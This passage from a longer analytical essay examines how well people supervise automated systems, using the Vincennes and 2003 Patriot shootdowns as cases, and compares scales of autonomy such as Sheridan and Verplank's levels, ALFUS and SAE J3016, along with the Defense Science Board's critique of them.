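Better software may therefore make each remaining mistake harder for a person to catch. Suppose an aid errs in 20 of 100 cases and its user notices half of the errors, so ten get through. An improved aid errs in five cases, but the user trusts it more and notices only one error, so four get through. The improved aid is still the better choice, but its user catches a fifth of the errors instead of half. Anyone who assumed the old detection rate would overestimate how much protection the user provides.

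### Feeling in control

Newer experiments in partly automated cars give little reason to expect that supervisors can tell when they are losing track and should ask for help. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), drivers dealt with "silent" failures, in which the automation stopped working properly without a warning. Slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of sufficient control, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

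The comparison between two steering methods is evidence against complacency as the explanation for that. In haptic shared control, the driver and the computer both act on the steering wheel continuously, while in traded control they take turns. Drivers felt more in control with the shared method and also reacted faster. None of the study's predicted links between behaviour and the feeling of sufficient control held up, so its surprising result needs to be replicated before anyone builds a theory on it. The result is still a good reason not to accept an operator's confidence as proof of control.

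Larger reviews still leave it uncertain how partial automation affects drivers' mental workload. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed. Some experiments found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

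### From the laboratory to the control room

Most of these experiments used people who had learned the task that day. Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis. A naval crew might be better at catching failures, because it has years of training and its members can correct one another.

Other differences point in the opposite direction. A researcher with an hour of simulator time has to make the automation fail at least once, and often makes it fail in 5 or 20 percent of cases. A system in service may work for months between serious failures, so its supervisors probably become more complacent than the students in experiments. Those students also aren't tired from a week of night shifts or afraid of dying.

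Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that results of this kind can predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that no one can predict from smaller experiments. In 2020 they reported finding no lumberjack effect among licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. This is a strong objection to forecasting how many mistakes a drone crew will make, but a weaker one to the modest claim that people can fail to check a machine, because accidents have shown that too.

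### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. The Airbus was flying to Dubai with 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system detected it almost immediately.

A sailor reported an identification signal associated with Iran's F-14 fighters, and the crew began to treat the aircraft as one. The crew checked the airline timetable again but did not find the flight, which had left late. They sent repeated warnings by radio, but most went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive, and none addressed it by its flight number. Some of the crew then reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship. About seven minutes after take-off, Captain William Rogers authorised the attack and the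 crew launched two missiles, killing everyone on the airliner.

Rogers was in the loop for the decision to fire. If he had done nothing, the missiles would have stayed on the ship.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's investigation. Recordings from the ship's computers showed that the airliner had been climbing throughout and had transmitted a civilian code, and that Aegis had measured this correctly. The operator had left the equipment set to the distance of Bandar Abbas, so the F-14 signal had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground there. Fogarty concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major part. He thought that after the first report of an F-14, members of the crew had fitted later information to the attack they were expecting.

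The investigation also led the Navy to re-examine its displays. The large screens showed the aircraft's position but not its altitude, which operators had to read as a number elsewhere. To see whether the aircraft was climbing, they had to compare successive numbers during a gunfight. The captain of the frigate *Sides*, which was nearby but not in the gunfight, was following the same aircraft and judged it to be no threat.

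Later writers have drawn different lessons. Peter W. Singer, the military writer, says that nobody in the crew was willing to challenge the computer. That does not fit the recordings well, since the computer's altitude and speed were right and the crew's reports were wrong. Other analysts suggest that an automatic change of track number was partly to blame. The airliner's first number had been reassigned to a distant American aircraft that really was descending, so an officer who asked about the old number would have received that aircraft's data. This explanation is plausible and would put some of the blame back on the system, but it is a reconstruction and was not the Navy's main finding.

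Aegis would not necessarily have done better alone, because its response would have depended on a firing statement that people had written before the airliner appeared. If the statement had covered only fast, descending contacts, the correct data would have prevented a launch. A broader statement covering any unidentified aircraft approaching from Bandar Abbas would have led Aegis to destroy the airliner sooner.

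### The Patriot batteries, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew believed the missile was coming at them and had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

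The British board of inquiry found several causes. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad and did not reflect the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery had no working link to the wider network that might have identified the aircraft. Its crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it turned.

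On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Officially, the unit had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre writes that the screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and that an officer ordered the launchers from standby to ready. The officer had meant only to prepare for a decision, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, without any further human decision.

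A US Defense Science Board task force reviewed Patriot's performance and in 2005 reported poor identification of friendly aircraft, poor communication between air-defence units and largely automatic procedures that did not suit the war. Those procedures made sense against a heavy missile attack, but Iraq launched only nine ballistic missiles at defended areas, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

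With those numbers, even a very accurate system would produce a large share of false alarms. If it recognised all nine missiles and mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise nine alarms for real missiles and about four for friendly aircraft, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. A crew that had practised mainly against simulated missiles would expect almost every alarm to be real.

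The task force wanted new software, displays and training to give operators more involvement and control. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army, later blamed both uncritical trust in the automation and training that consisted too much of routine drills. His explanation fits the British board's remark about trust but goes further than the inquiries did. The battery crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to respond, received no friendly signal and saw what appeared to be a missile diving at them. Even if they had distrusted the computer, they would have had little evidence to contradict it.

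### Displays, training and trust

The *Vincennes* crew misread correct data and the Patriot crews acted on false data, so no single remedy would have prevented all three shootdowns. Having a person in the loop did not help on the *Vincennes*. Requiring another approval from the Patriot crews would have helped little unless they also had more time or a second source of information.

Displays are the easiest thing to improve. Endsley and Kiris (1993), in *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft*, tested ways for a computer to show its confidence in a recommendation. Forty-five Air Force pilots and 45 students chose between three options in cockpit and driving scenarios. They saw the computer's confidence as percentages, bars, ranks or the words "high", "medium" and "low", or did not see it at all. Both groups decided fastest with the words.

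Speed is a limited measure because a person can decide quickly and be wrong. Endsley and Kiris cite an experiment by Selcon in which showing confidence percentages helped people only when one option was clearly ahead. When the options were close, people took longer than they did without percentages. That delay may be desirable in a decision to attack, since a commander should want people to hesitate between two nearly equal options if there is time.

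People tend to be unprepared for the first failure after a long run of good performance, but training can let them experience failures before they matter. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* reports an experiment by Merlo, Wickens and Yeh in which people who had adapted to imperfect automation could adjust their trust and perform better. None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis gave participants such training, so some of the losses it found might be avoidable.

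Too many failures make people distrust automation. Hobbs and Li describe how people often begin by assuming that automation is perfect, then quickly lose trust once it errs. In a study of a system that prevents fighter jets from hitting the ground, one pilot said a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

That system, Auto GCAS, reverses the usual roles, with the pilot flying and the computer supervising. The computer takes over only when a crash is imminent, and later than a pilot would normally react, so that it doesn't get in the way. Hobbs and Li credit the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s after it entered service in 2014. Computers are well suited to this kind of supervision because long waits don't degrade their performance. But the task is also unusually simple, since a terrain map and the aircraft's position are enough to predict a collision with the ground.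 A computer has no equivalent map for detecting that an officer is about to approve an attack on the wrong truck.

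## Scales with more levels, from Sheridan's ten to driving automation

In three of the five conditions in Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment, participants worked unaided, received recommendations or gave consent. These jobs are quite different, but they all count as human in the loop. Engineers have wanted finer distinctions since at least the 1970s and have produced many scales with more levels.

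### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

The best-known scale has ten levels, which describe ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. Two MIT engineers, Sheridan and Verplank (1978), presented it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their manipulator arms and sensors. They did not expect robots to do undersea work alone any time soon, and favoured adding modest computer aids to teleoperated machines and leaving the planning and decisions to people, at least at first.

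| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing | Loop category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out what the person has already decided | Nothing happens | In |
| 2 | Helps to work out the options | Nothing happens | In |
| 3 | Helps to work out the options and suggests one | Nothing happens | In |
| 4 | Selects an action, which the person may or may not take | Nothing happens | In |
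| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Nothing happens | In |
| 6 | Selects an action and announces it in time for the person to stop it | The computer acts | On |
| 7 | Does the whole job, then always reports it | The computer acts | On, if the person can reverse the act or stop the next one |
| 8 | Does the whole job, then reports it if asked | The computer acts | As for level 7, if the person asks |
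| 9 | Does the whole job, then reports it if the computer decides to | The computer acts | Usually out |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job, and whether to report it | The computer may act | Usually out |

At levels 1 to 5, the machine takes no action without the person's input. The levels differ in how much thinking the person does, from making the whole decision at level 1 to approving the machine's suggestion with a single click at level 5.

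At level 6 the person has a veto, and its value depends on how long the person has to use it. In the 1978 wording, the computer informs the person in plenty of time to stop the action. In a version that Sheridan and two colleagues published in 2000, the computer allows only a restricted time. A survey boat that announces each turn 20 seconds ahead fits both versions, but a gun that gives its operator half a second to intervene fits only the newer one.

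At level 7 and above, the computer acts before the person can veto the action. This still counts as supervision only if the person can reverse the action, such as a boat's wrong turn, or stop the next one, such as another shot from an automatic gun.

Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in the information loop, meaning what the person learns. At level 8, a supervisor who asks for a report after every shot can halt the gun almost as quickly as at level 7. At level 9, the computer decides what to report and may leave out its own mistakes. A second camera and a stop switch could put even a level 9 supervisor back on the loop. The levels don't specify whether there is a stop switch, so a number above 6 does not by itself determine the category.

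### Four stages, each with its own level

The ten levels mostly describe decision-making, but a computer can also gather the information for a decision or carry it out. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Each stage has its own level of automation, from low to high.

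In a mountain rescue, a drone might sweep its thermal camera across a slope by itself (high automation for acquiring information) and outline every warm shape (fairly high for analysis). The pilot picks the shape to inspect (low for deciding), and the drone flies there without further help (high for acting). A single number would describe this drone poorly because its level of automation differs between functions.

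The model is meant as a design method in which designers choose a level for each stage, then estimate its effect on people's workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. They also consider the automation's reliability, the consequences of a wrong decision and how easily the parts fit together. If the results are poor, they change the levels and repeat the evaluation. Parasuraman and his co-authors thought this evaluation necessary because automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing them, a view the takeover experiments support.

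Other schemes divide the work by function or by task. Endsley and Kaber, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, built their ten levels from four functions: monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. A person, a computer or both can perform each function. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* describes a prototype control station for several drones, with separate levels for allocating tasks, planning routes, analysing images and controlling weapons. The operator could leave route planning to the computer and keep control of the weapons.

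A classification can also grade each stage of each task, since route planning and weapon control each involve acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Four tasks with four stages each would need 16 grades, a precise description that few operators could remember during a mission.

### Clough's levels for drones

In 2002, Bruce Clough of the US Air Force Research Laboratory proposed grading drones by what they can do. His paper *Metrics, Schmetrics! How the Heck Do You Determine a UAV's Autonomy Anyway?* set out 11 "autonomous control levels", from 0 for a remotely piloted drone to 10 for a fully autonomous one.

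*Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) divides Clough's scale into two bands. Levels 0 to 5 rate a single drone on how well it perceives its situation, analyses and decides, and communicates and cooperates. A drone at level 1 carries out a plan that people loaded before take-off, one at level 2 can switch to another plan during the flight, and drones at levels 3 and 4 cope with a growing range of faults and unexpected events. Levels 6 to 10 rate groups of drones on how well they perform each part of Boyd's OODA cycle. Level 5 does not fit neatly into the single-drone band, because Clough calls it real-time coordination of several vehicles.

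Clough's levels measure what a vehicle can do, whereas the loop categories depend on what it is allowed to do, so above level 0 a vehicle's level doesn't determine its loop category. A drone that can plan its own route around a storm might fly it immediately or wait for the pilot's approval, and it is equally capable either way. The scale is therefore useful to an air force deciding what to buy, but much less useful to an investigator who wants to know who approved a strike.

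The scale also combines how well a drone handles problems with whether it works with others. A drone that works alone can't get far past the middle of the scale, even if it can handle a storm, an engine fault and a missing runway on the same flight.

### ALFUS and its three axes

By 2003, several US agencies had their own autonomy scales, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) brought them together to agree on a common one. Huang, Messina and Albus report in *Autonomy Level Specification for Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles* that the participants disagreed about whether to use numbers at all. Some preferred named modes, because the step from 3 to 4 may be much larger than from 4 to 5. Others replied that soldiers relate better to numbers, and the group chose a scale up to 10.

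The result was the Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems framework, or ALFUS. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, explain its main idea with a washing machine, which runs a whole cycle without help, though nobody would call it highly autonomous. A machine's independence means little without knowing how hard its job is, so ALFUS has three axes:

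- Mission complexity covers matters such as time limits, precision, collaboration with others, rules of engagement and adversaries.
- Environmental difficulty covers terrain, weather, light, radio interference and how much the surroundings change.
- Human independence covers how much of the sensing, planning and deciding the vehicle does by itself.

To build a score, an evaluator first grades the vehicle on several metrics for each axis, such as the share of the plan that its own computers produce. The score for the axis is the weighted average of those grades,

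*A = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)*,

where each *m* is a grade and each *w* is its weight. Suppose a delivery robot gets 8 for making its own plans, 6 for running without attention and 2 for telling the right people about problems. If planning counts double, its human independence is (16 + 6 + 2) / 4 = 6. With equal weights it is 16 / 3, or about 5.3. The framework is generic, and each programme adapts it to its own needs, so one programme's 6 may not equal another's.

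Huang and colleagues say an evaluator could average the three axes in the same way to get a single number, but they think it would probably be over-simplified.

Baker and Phillips reproduce NIST's reference descriptions for each axis. The descriptions for human independence combine the person's role with the share of time spent interacting with the vehicle.

| Human independence | The person's role | Time spent interacting | Nearest loop category |
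|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Controls the vehicle remotely | Not stated | In |
| 1–3 | Decides and sets waypoints | 66–95% | In |
| 4–6 | Approves decisions and sets tactical goals | 36–65% | In |
| 7–9 | Sets strategic goals and receives reports | 6–35% | On, if the person can intervene |
| 10 | Hardly takes part | Close to zero | Usually out |

Baker and Phillips regard the 11 levels as really five, because levels 7, 8 and 9 share one description and each of the two groups of levels below them shares its own.

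Classifying a vehicle by the person's role can give a different level from classifying it by how long the person is needed. If a mine-hunting submersible searches for ten hours and then surfaces for 20 minutes to get permission to place a charge, it needs a person for about 3 percent of the mission. That small share of time would put it near level 10, but its role classification is levels 4 to 6 because a person approves its decision. Role is the better guide to human control, since a short approval can matter more than hours of monitoring the search.

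An article from JAPCC, NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, applies the three axes to two aircraft. A long-endurance drone has a complex mission and flies at around 0.3 times the speed of sound, within reach of many air defences. A hypersonic strike vehicle is harder to fly but has a simpler mission, much like a cruise missile's. The article rates the strike vehicle as more autonomous, which is reasonable because a good autopilot can deliver a warhead to a target that people have already chosen. The comparison shows that independence doesn't have to increase with mission complexity, a difference that averaging the axes would hide.

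Huang and colleagues also postulate, but have not tested, that a mission's risk grows with the gap between what it requires and what the vehicle can do. Even so, comparing a vehicle with a particular mission is probably a better use of the scores than ranking vehicles against one another.

*Beyond Pixie Dust* (2022), a briefing from the Mitchell Institute, an American air-power think tank, criticises ALFUS for not specifically addressing uncrewed aircraft and proposes a separate framework for them. This criticism is only partly fair. ALFUS explicitly covers aerial vehicles, but its early work concentrated on an Army programme, and its list of environmental difficulties includes bushes, ditches and trenches. The project's web page, NIST's *Autonomy Levels For Unmanned Systems* (2010), now carries a notice that the institute no longer updates it. Huang's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems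 (ALFUS) Framework Volume I* reports that the working group became a subcommittee of the Society of Automotive Engineers, which publishes the levels of driving automation.

### SAE's levels of driving automation

The Society of Automotive Engineers, now called SAE International, describes six levels for road vehicles in its standard J3016. Regulators of drones and ships have their own scales, but J3016 is the best known. In the current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to it. The fallback is what happens when the system can't continue. The operational design domain is the set of conditions the system is built for, such as motorways in dry weather.

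| Level | Name | Who performs the driving task | Who handles the fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The driver | The driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The driver, while the system steers or controls speed | The driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The system steers and controls speed; the driver watches the road | The driver, immediately | Limited |
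| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system | A person, after a request | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | The system | The system | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system | The system | Wherever a person could drive |

On a clear motorway, cars with level 2, 3 and 4 systems may drive identically until thick fog comes in. The driver of the level 2 car should already be watching the road and must take over at once. The level 3 system prompts its user to take over and, as CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains, gives an inattentive person some time to get ready. The level 4 system brings the car to a safe stop by itself. The levels are divided this way because, according to an older edition of the standard (SAE International, 2016), driving and handling the fallback are separate functions, and a system that can do one can't necessarily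 do the other.

The line between levels 3 and 4 is less clear than the table suggests. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the 2021 revision allows some automated fallback at level 3 and some alerts to the people inside at level 4. The remaining difference is whether safety depends on a person responding.

A level means little unless the conditions in which the system works are also given. A system that parks empty cars in a single garage could be at level 4, while one that drives on every motorway in a country but sometimes needs help would be at level 3. Most drivers would get more use out of the level 3 system. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* adds that the levels describe features, not whole vehicles, because a car may have several features and none is always switched on.

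The levels also describe how people are supposed to behave. The international version of *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* gives the example of a driver who uses adaptive cruise control without watching the road. That person still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. Similarly, a level 2 car remains level 2 if its driver falls asleep, but the driver is no longer on the loop for steering.

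Level 3 doesn't fit neatly into the three loop categories, which have no term for a person who is on call. The user can take over but doesn't have to watch, so a user reading a book is out of the loop while the car steers. But the car still depends on that user to respond when it issues a request to take over.

People may drive or assist uncrewed road vehicles remotely. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) lists terms for remote support among that year's additions. A remote driver performs the driving task, while a remote assistant only gives information or advice. If a remote driver steers a delivery van with no automation, the van is at level 0 although nobody is inside. If a level 4 van stops at a fallen tree and waits for a remote assistant to choose a way around it, a human is in the loop for choosing the path but out of the loop for steering along it,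 and the van remains at level 4.

### One patrol vehicle on every scale

An unarmed, uncrewed vehicle patrols the perimeter road of an airfield at night. It follows a stored route, steers around obstacles and stops safely by itself if a sensor fails or fog comes in. Its software detects people in the thermal image and proposes following anyone near the fence, but waits for a guard to approve. The guard can stop the vehicle at any time. However, the guard has ten vehicles on the screen and spends only six minutes of each hour on this one.

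The next table gives the vehicle's grade on each scale before and after a software change that lets it follow people without approval. The change halves the guard's attention, from six minutes an hour to three. Clough's scale is for aircraft, so the vehicle's grade on it is an analogy.

| Scale | Driving the route | Following a person | Following without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop terms | On the loop for six minutes an hour, otherwise out | In the loop | On the loop for three minutes an hour, otherwise out |
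| Sheridan and Verplank | 7, since the map always shows what the vehicle has done | 5 | 7 |
| Four stages | High for all four | High, except for deciding | High for all four |
| Clough | About 3 for the whole vehicle | About 3 for the whole vehicle | Still about 3 |
| ALFUS, human independence by time | 7–9 for the whole vehicle | 7–9 for the whole vehicle | Close to 10 |
| SAE J3016 | 4 | Not covered | Driving stays at 4 |

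A salesperson could truthfully advertise the vehicle's driving as level 4 out of 5, while a critic could rate the same vehicle 3 out of 10. The ratings differ because SAE's scale is based on who handles a failure, Clough's on how well the vehicle copes with trouble, and Sheridan and Verplank's on who makes the decisions.

The software change matters most to people near the fence, because a robot may now follow them without anyone having sent it. It doesn't affect the grade on Clough's scale or SAE's. Other changes could affect one of those grades instead. If the ten vehicles learned to divide the perimeter among themselves, they could rise to Clough's upper band while the guard still approved each pursuit. If a vehicle needed the guard to take over in fog, its driving would drop to SAE's level 3, but its Sheridan and Verplank numbers in normal operation would stay the same.

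The ALFUS average is even stranger, because changing its weights can raise it more than removing a person from a decision does. Suppose the vehicle scores 3 for mission complexity, 3 for environmental difficulty and 8 for human independence. With equal weights, the average is about 4.7. Removing the guard's approval raises human independence to 10 and the average to about 5.3. If the evaluator instead keeps the guard's approval and gives human independence double weight, the average rises to 5.5.

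Huang and colleagues graded a very similar case, a hypothetical team of vehicles guarding NIST's grounds, without reducing it to a single number. One vehicle has level 5 for mobility, 3 for reconnaissance and 4 for communication, and the team gets separate grades for what its members do together, such as driving in convoy. These grades are much more informative than an average would be.

### Proposals from 2024 and 2025

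All of these scales require knowledge of the vehicle's design or of the people who operate it, which someone watching an unknown drone from the ground does not have. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, proposes estimating the level from what the machine visibly does. An observer's software records the machine's actions as a sequence and compares it with what a human operator would do, taken from a table made beforehand. The edit distance between the two sequences is the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. If a human would go forward, turn left, go forward and stop, and the machine does the same but goes forward twice before the turn, the distance is 1. Pittman converts the distance into one of five levels, with larger distances giving higher levels.

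He presents the measure as theoretical and claims only that it gives a minimum level, since a machine may be able to do more than it shows. Even that claim seems too strong. The measure treats behaviour unlike a human's as autonomous, so a clumsy remote pilot might get a high level, while software trained to imitate a good pilot would get a low one. The algorithm also leaves out any action missing from the human table, even though a manoeuvre no human would attempt is surely among the best clues that a computer is flying.

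Pittman reviews an alternative by Meakin (2021), based on the share of changes in the surroundings that a system handles without its supervisor. If conditions change 100 times and the supervisor steps in ten times, the share is 90 percent. This share is closer to what people usually mean by autonomy, but an outside observer would not know when the supervisor stepped in.

Bae, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Cooperative Levels of Multiple-Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, go back to the three loop categories, which they find too general by themselves, and apply them to mixed fleets of air, ground and surface vehicles. They divide cooperation into five tasks:

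- A: breaking the mission into smaller tasks
- B: recognising which vehicle can do what
- C: allocating the tasks
- D: putting them in order
- E: reallocating tasks when new ones appear

Each gets a 1 for human in the loop, a 2 for on the loop or a 3 for out of the loop. In one example, a pilot breaks the mission into tasks and checks which vehicles suit which tasks. The vehicles then divide the tasks by a computerised auction and arrange the order among themselves, while the pilot monitors the allocation of any new tasks. The code for this fleet is A1-B1-C3-D3-E2.

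Five tasks with three possible grades give 3⁵ = 243 codes. Bae and colleagues call these levels, but many of them can't be ranked against each other. A fleet with the code A3-B3-C1-D1-E2 has the same total as their fleet, yet its computers decide what needs doing and a person assigns the work. Neither fleet is more autonomous than the other in any useful sense. The code is still an excellent description, because it shows which loop category applies to each function. Their advice to raise the grades for A, B and E is harder to accept, since a commander may have good reasons to decide personally what the mission includes.

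Baker and Phillips wanted levels for satellites that match those for cars and aircraft. At level 0, people on the ground make every decision, except that the satellite can put itself into a safe mode when something goes wrong. At level 1 it also reports an assessment of its situation, and at level 2 it forecasts risks and proposes remedies. At level 3 it carries out those remedies without approval, but still needs approval for its mission plans. At level 4 it makes and carries out mission plans and reports the results. At level 5 it sets the terms of its own missions and, much like a computer at Sheridan and Verplank's level 8, reports on request.

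Level 3 combines two loop categories, since people on the ground are in the loop for mission plans but at most on the loop for repairs. Even at level 0, the lowest, the satellite switches to safe mode without human approval, which is sensible because it may be out of contact when a fault occurs.

Baker and Phillips acknowledge that their levels don't yet account for the complexity of the mission and the surroundings, which ALFUS added, and that some of their terms are undefined and open to interpretation. They expect the levels to be useful in marketing and in talking to lawmakers and the public, but of little help to the engineers who build satellites. An engineer who hears that a satellite is at level 3 would still need a list of the faults it may correct by itself.

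## Arguments against levels of autonomy and the replies

The best-known attack on levels of autonomy is the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), which urged the Pentagon to abandon them. Its task force of independent advisers wanted the US military to use more autonomy. The Pentagon had asked them to find new uses for autonomy and to explain what was holding it back. They reviewed the technology, the armed services' plans and current research, including many Pentagon-funded studies on levels.

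Planners had turned the levels into development roadmaps, with each level as a milestone. The Board called this counterproductive because it drew attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operators work together. A team that has to reach the next level will build whatever function that level requires, but it may neglect the display that shows operators what the drone is doing, or the software that helps when a mission goes wrong. The military then needs extra people to make up for what was neglected.

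The Board also objected that a level implies one grade for a whole mission, although a vehicle performs many functions at once and people and computers share each one differently. It thought levels added to commanders' fears of uncontrolled machines by presenting autonomy as a black box instead of something people and computers do together.

However, the Board acknowledged that Sheridan meant his levels as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a computer share work at a given moment. It mainly criticized planners for using them as a roadmap. A scale can describe a finished drone fairly well even if it is a bad plan for building one.

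The evidence that levels caused the trouble is weak. The Board reported that a single combat air patrol often took 170 people to support, but it attributed this to demand, which had grown from an expected 20 continuous patrols to 85. At 170 people each, 85 patrols would take 14,450 people. Staffing on that scale is a good reason to improve the design, but it doesn't show that drones designed without levels would have needed fewer people.

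### The Board's replacement and what became of it

The Board proposed a "reference framework" for examining a design in three ways. First, designers decide what the computer does and what the person does in each task of the vehicle operator, the leader who coordinates several vehicles, and the mission commander. Second, they consider each stage of the mission, from preparation and take-off to landing, since the best division of work may change along the way. Third, they examine five trade-offs that extra autonomy can upset.

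| Trade-off | What can go wrong | The Board's example or warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Best performance in expected conditions or resilience in unexpected ones | The system copes badly with surprises | Patrols that needed far more people than planned |
| Efficient or thorough planning | The vehicle keeps following a plan that no longer fits | Operators improvise a new plan and miss important limits |
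| Central or distributed decisions | Coordination takes too much effort | Commanders micromanage individual vehicles |
| A close view or a wide one | People receive more data than they can use | Predator data required 30 percent more analysts, but only 5 percent of it reached soldiers on foot |
| Short-term or long-term goals | People and machines get the wrong responsibilities | Automatic take-off and landing could have saved 30 percent of Predator operating costs |

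These are useful questions, and a level would hide details like those in the last two examples. But the framework gives designers no way to calculate an answer, and two teams could work carefully through all five trade-offs and build very different drones. It also doesn't produce a short description that a buyer could use to compare them.

The advice had some effect on research planning. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing by the head of the Pentagon's autonomy research group, began with the Defense Science Board's definition of autonomy and its three-part framework. But a slide is weak evidence that engineers changed how they worked. When the Board returned to autonomy in 2016, it concentrated on building trust and getting autonomous systems into use faster.

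Weapons policy continued to use categories after the Board's report. Directive 3000.09 appeared four months later with three categories of weapon, and the 2023 version, as quoted by the legal scholar Heller (2023), still names operator-supervised weapons. The directive uses its categories to decide which weapons need special approval, while the Board was writing about design, so the two don't quite contradict each other. Engineers also continued to devise levels for cars, drone fleets and satellites.

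### The seven deadly myths

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, supported the Board and extended its argument. The two works are not fully independent, since the Board had drawn repeatedly on earlier research by David Woods, one of the article's four authors. The myths they reject are:

1. Autonomy is a single quantity.
2. Levels of autonomy are a sound scientific basis for development roadmaps.
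3. Autonomy is a component that engineers can install, or a "widget".
4. Autonomous systems really are autonomous.
5. Full autonomy removes the need for people and machines to work together.
6. More autonomous machines simply replace or multiply human abilities.
7. Full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

They answer the first myth by distinguishing self-sufficiency, which is how well a machine can look after itself, from self-directedness, which is how free it is from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed. A mistake would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers managed the rovers closely and left some of their abilities unused. The opposite error is to give a machine more freedom than it can handle. Even a capable machine with the right amount of freedom can cause trouble if its operators cannot tell what it is doing.

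The fourth myth is wrong because every machine depends on the conditions it was built for. A household thermostat works well by itself, but not outdoors in Antarctica. Bradshaw and his co-authors make a similar point about a Navy SEAL, who seems highly autonomous but relies on a team and the rest of the Navy.

They answer the last three myths by arguing that automation changes people's work instead of just removing some of it. A household robot's owner no longer does the chore but has to set goals and check progress. They also cite Woods and Erik Hollnagel's "law of stretched systems", according to which people use any improvement to demand more work at a faster pace. The growth from 20 patrols to 85 fits this law well. Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018), in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, later warned military buyers against assuming that automation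 reduces staff, training and errors. John Hawley, who had studied the Patriot shootdowns, co-wrote the paper.

Bradshaw and colleagues also list seven objections to levels in particular. The most damaging is that it is not always clear which of two actions belongs higher on the scale. They are also right that levels describe how people and machines divide a task, but not how they help each other with it. Their complaint that levels don't tell software engineers what to build is weaker, because hardly any classification does.

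### Five assumptions behind a scale

A scale of autonomy has to put all machines in one order, which is hard to do with a pressure-plate mine and an advanced drone that needs approval for every act. The mine has almost no abilities, but nobody controls it once it is in the ground. The drone can navigate, recognise vehicles and plan an attack, but does none of these until a person agrees. The mine is more autonomous if autonomy means freedom from control, and the drone is more autonomous if it means ability. Definitions of autonomous weapons usually rely on freedom from control, which is why, as *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out, they include missile-defence guns that navies have used for decades.

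Greater machine autonomy can increase human control, although many people assume the opposite. A guided bomb does more on its own than an unguided one, yet gives its user more control over where it lands. If half of the unguided bombs fall within 100 metres of the aiming point and half of the guided ones within 5 metres, the guided bomb's circle has 1/400 of the area. Human control does decrease when the machine chooses the target, because the machine is then making the decision instead of carrying out a person's.

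The third assumption, that a vehicle keeps one grade for a whole mission, fails for any drone whose pilot takes off by hand and then switches to a stored route. Such cases support grading each phase separately, which is close to what Sheridan intended.

A high grade doesn't reliably predict danger either. A rough estimate of the harm from a system is

*harm = number of actions × chance of error × harm per error*.

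One objection to levels of autonomy is that they don't measure how much harm a vehicle can do. If an unsupervised mapping drone makes 1,000 flights over empty moorland and crashes on 1 percent of them, its owner loses ten drones. If an armed drone makes 100 strikes with human approval and 1 percent are mistakes, it attacks one wrong target, which is far worse. The *Vincennes* had a human in the loop and killed 290 people. But for the same drone on the same task, removing a competent reviewer will usually raise the chance of error, so the level does help in comparing two versions of one system.

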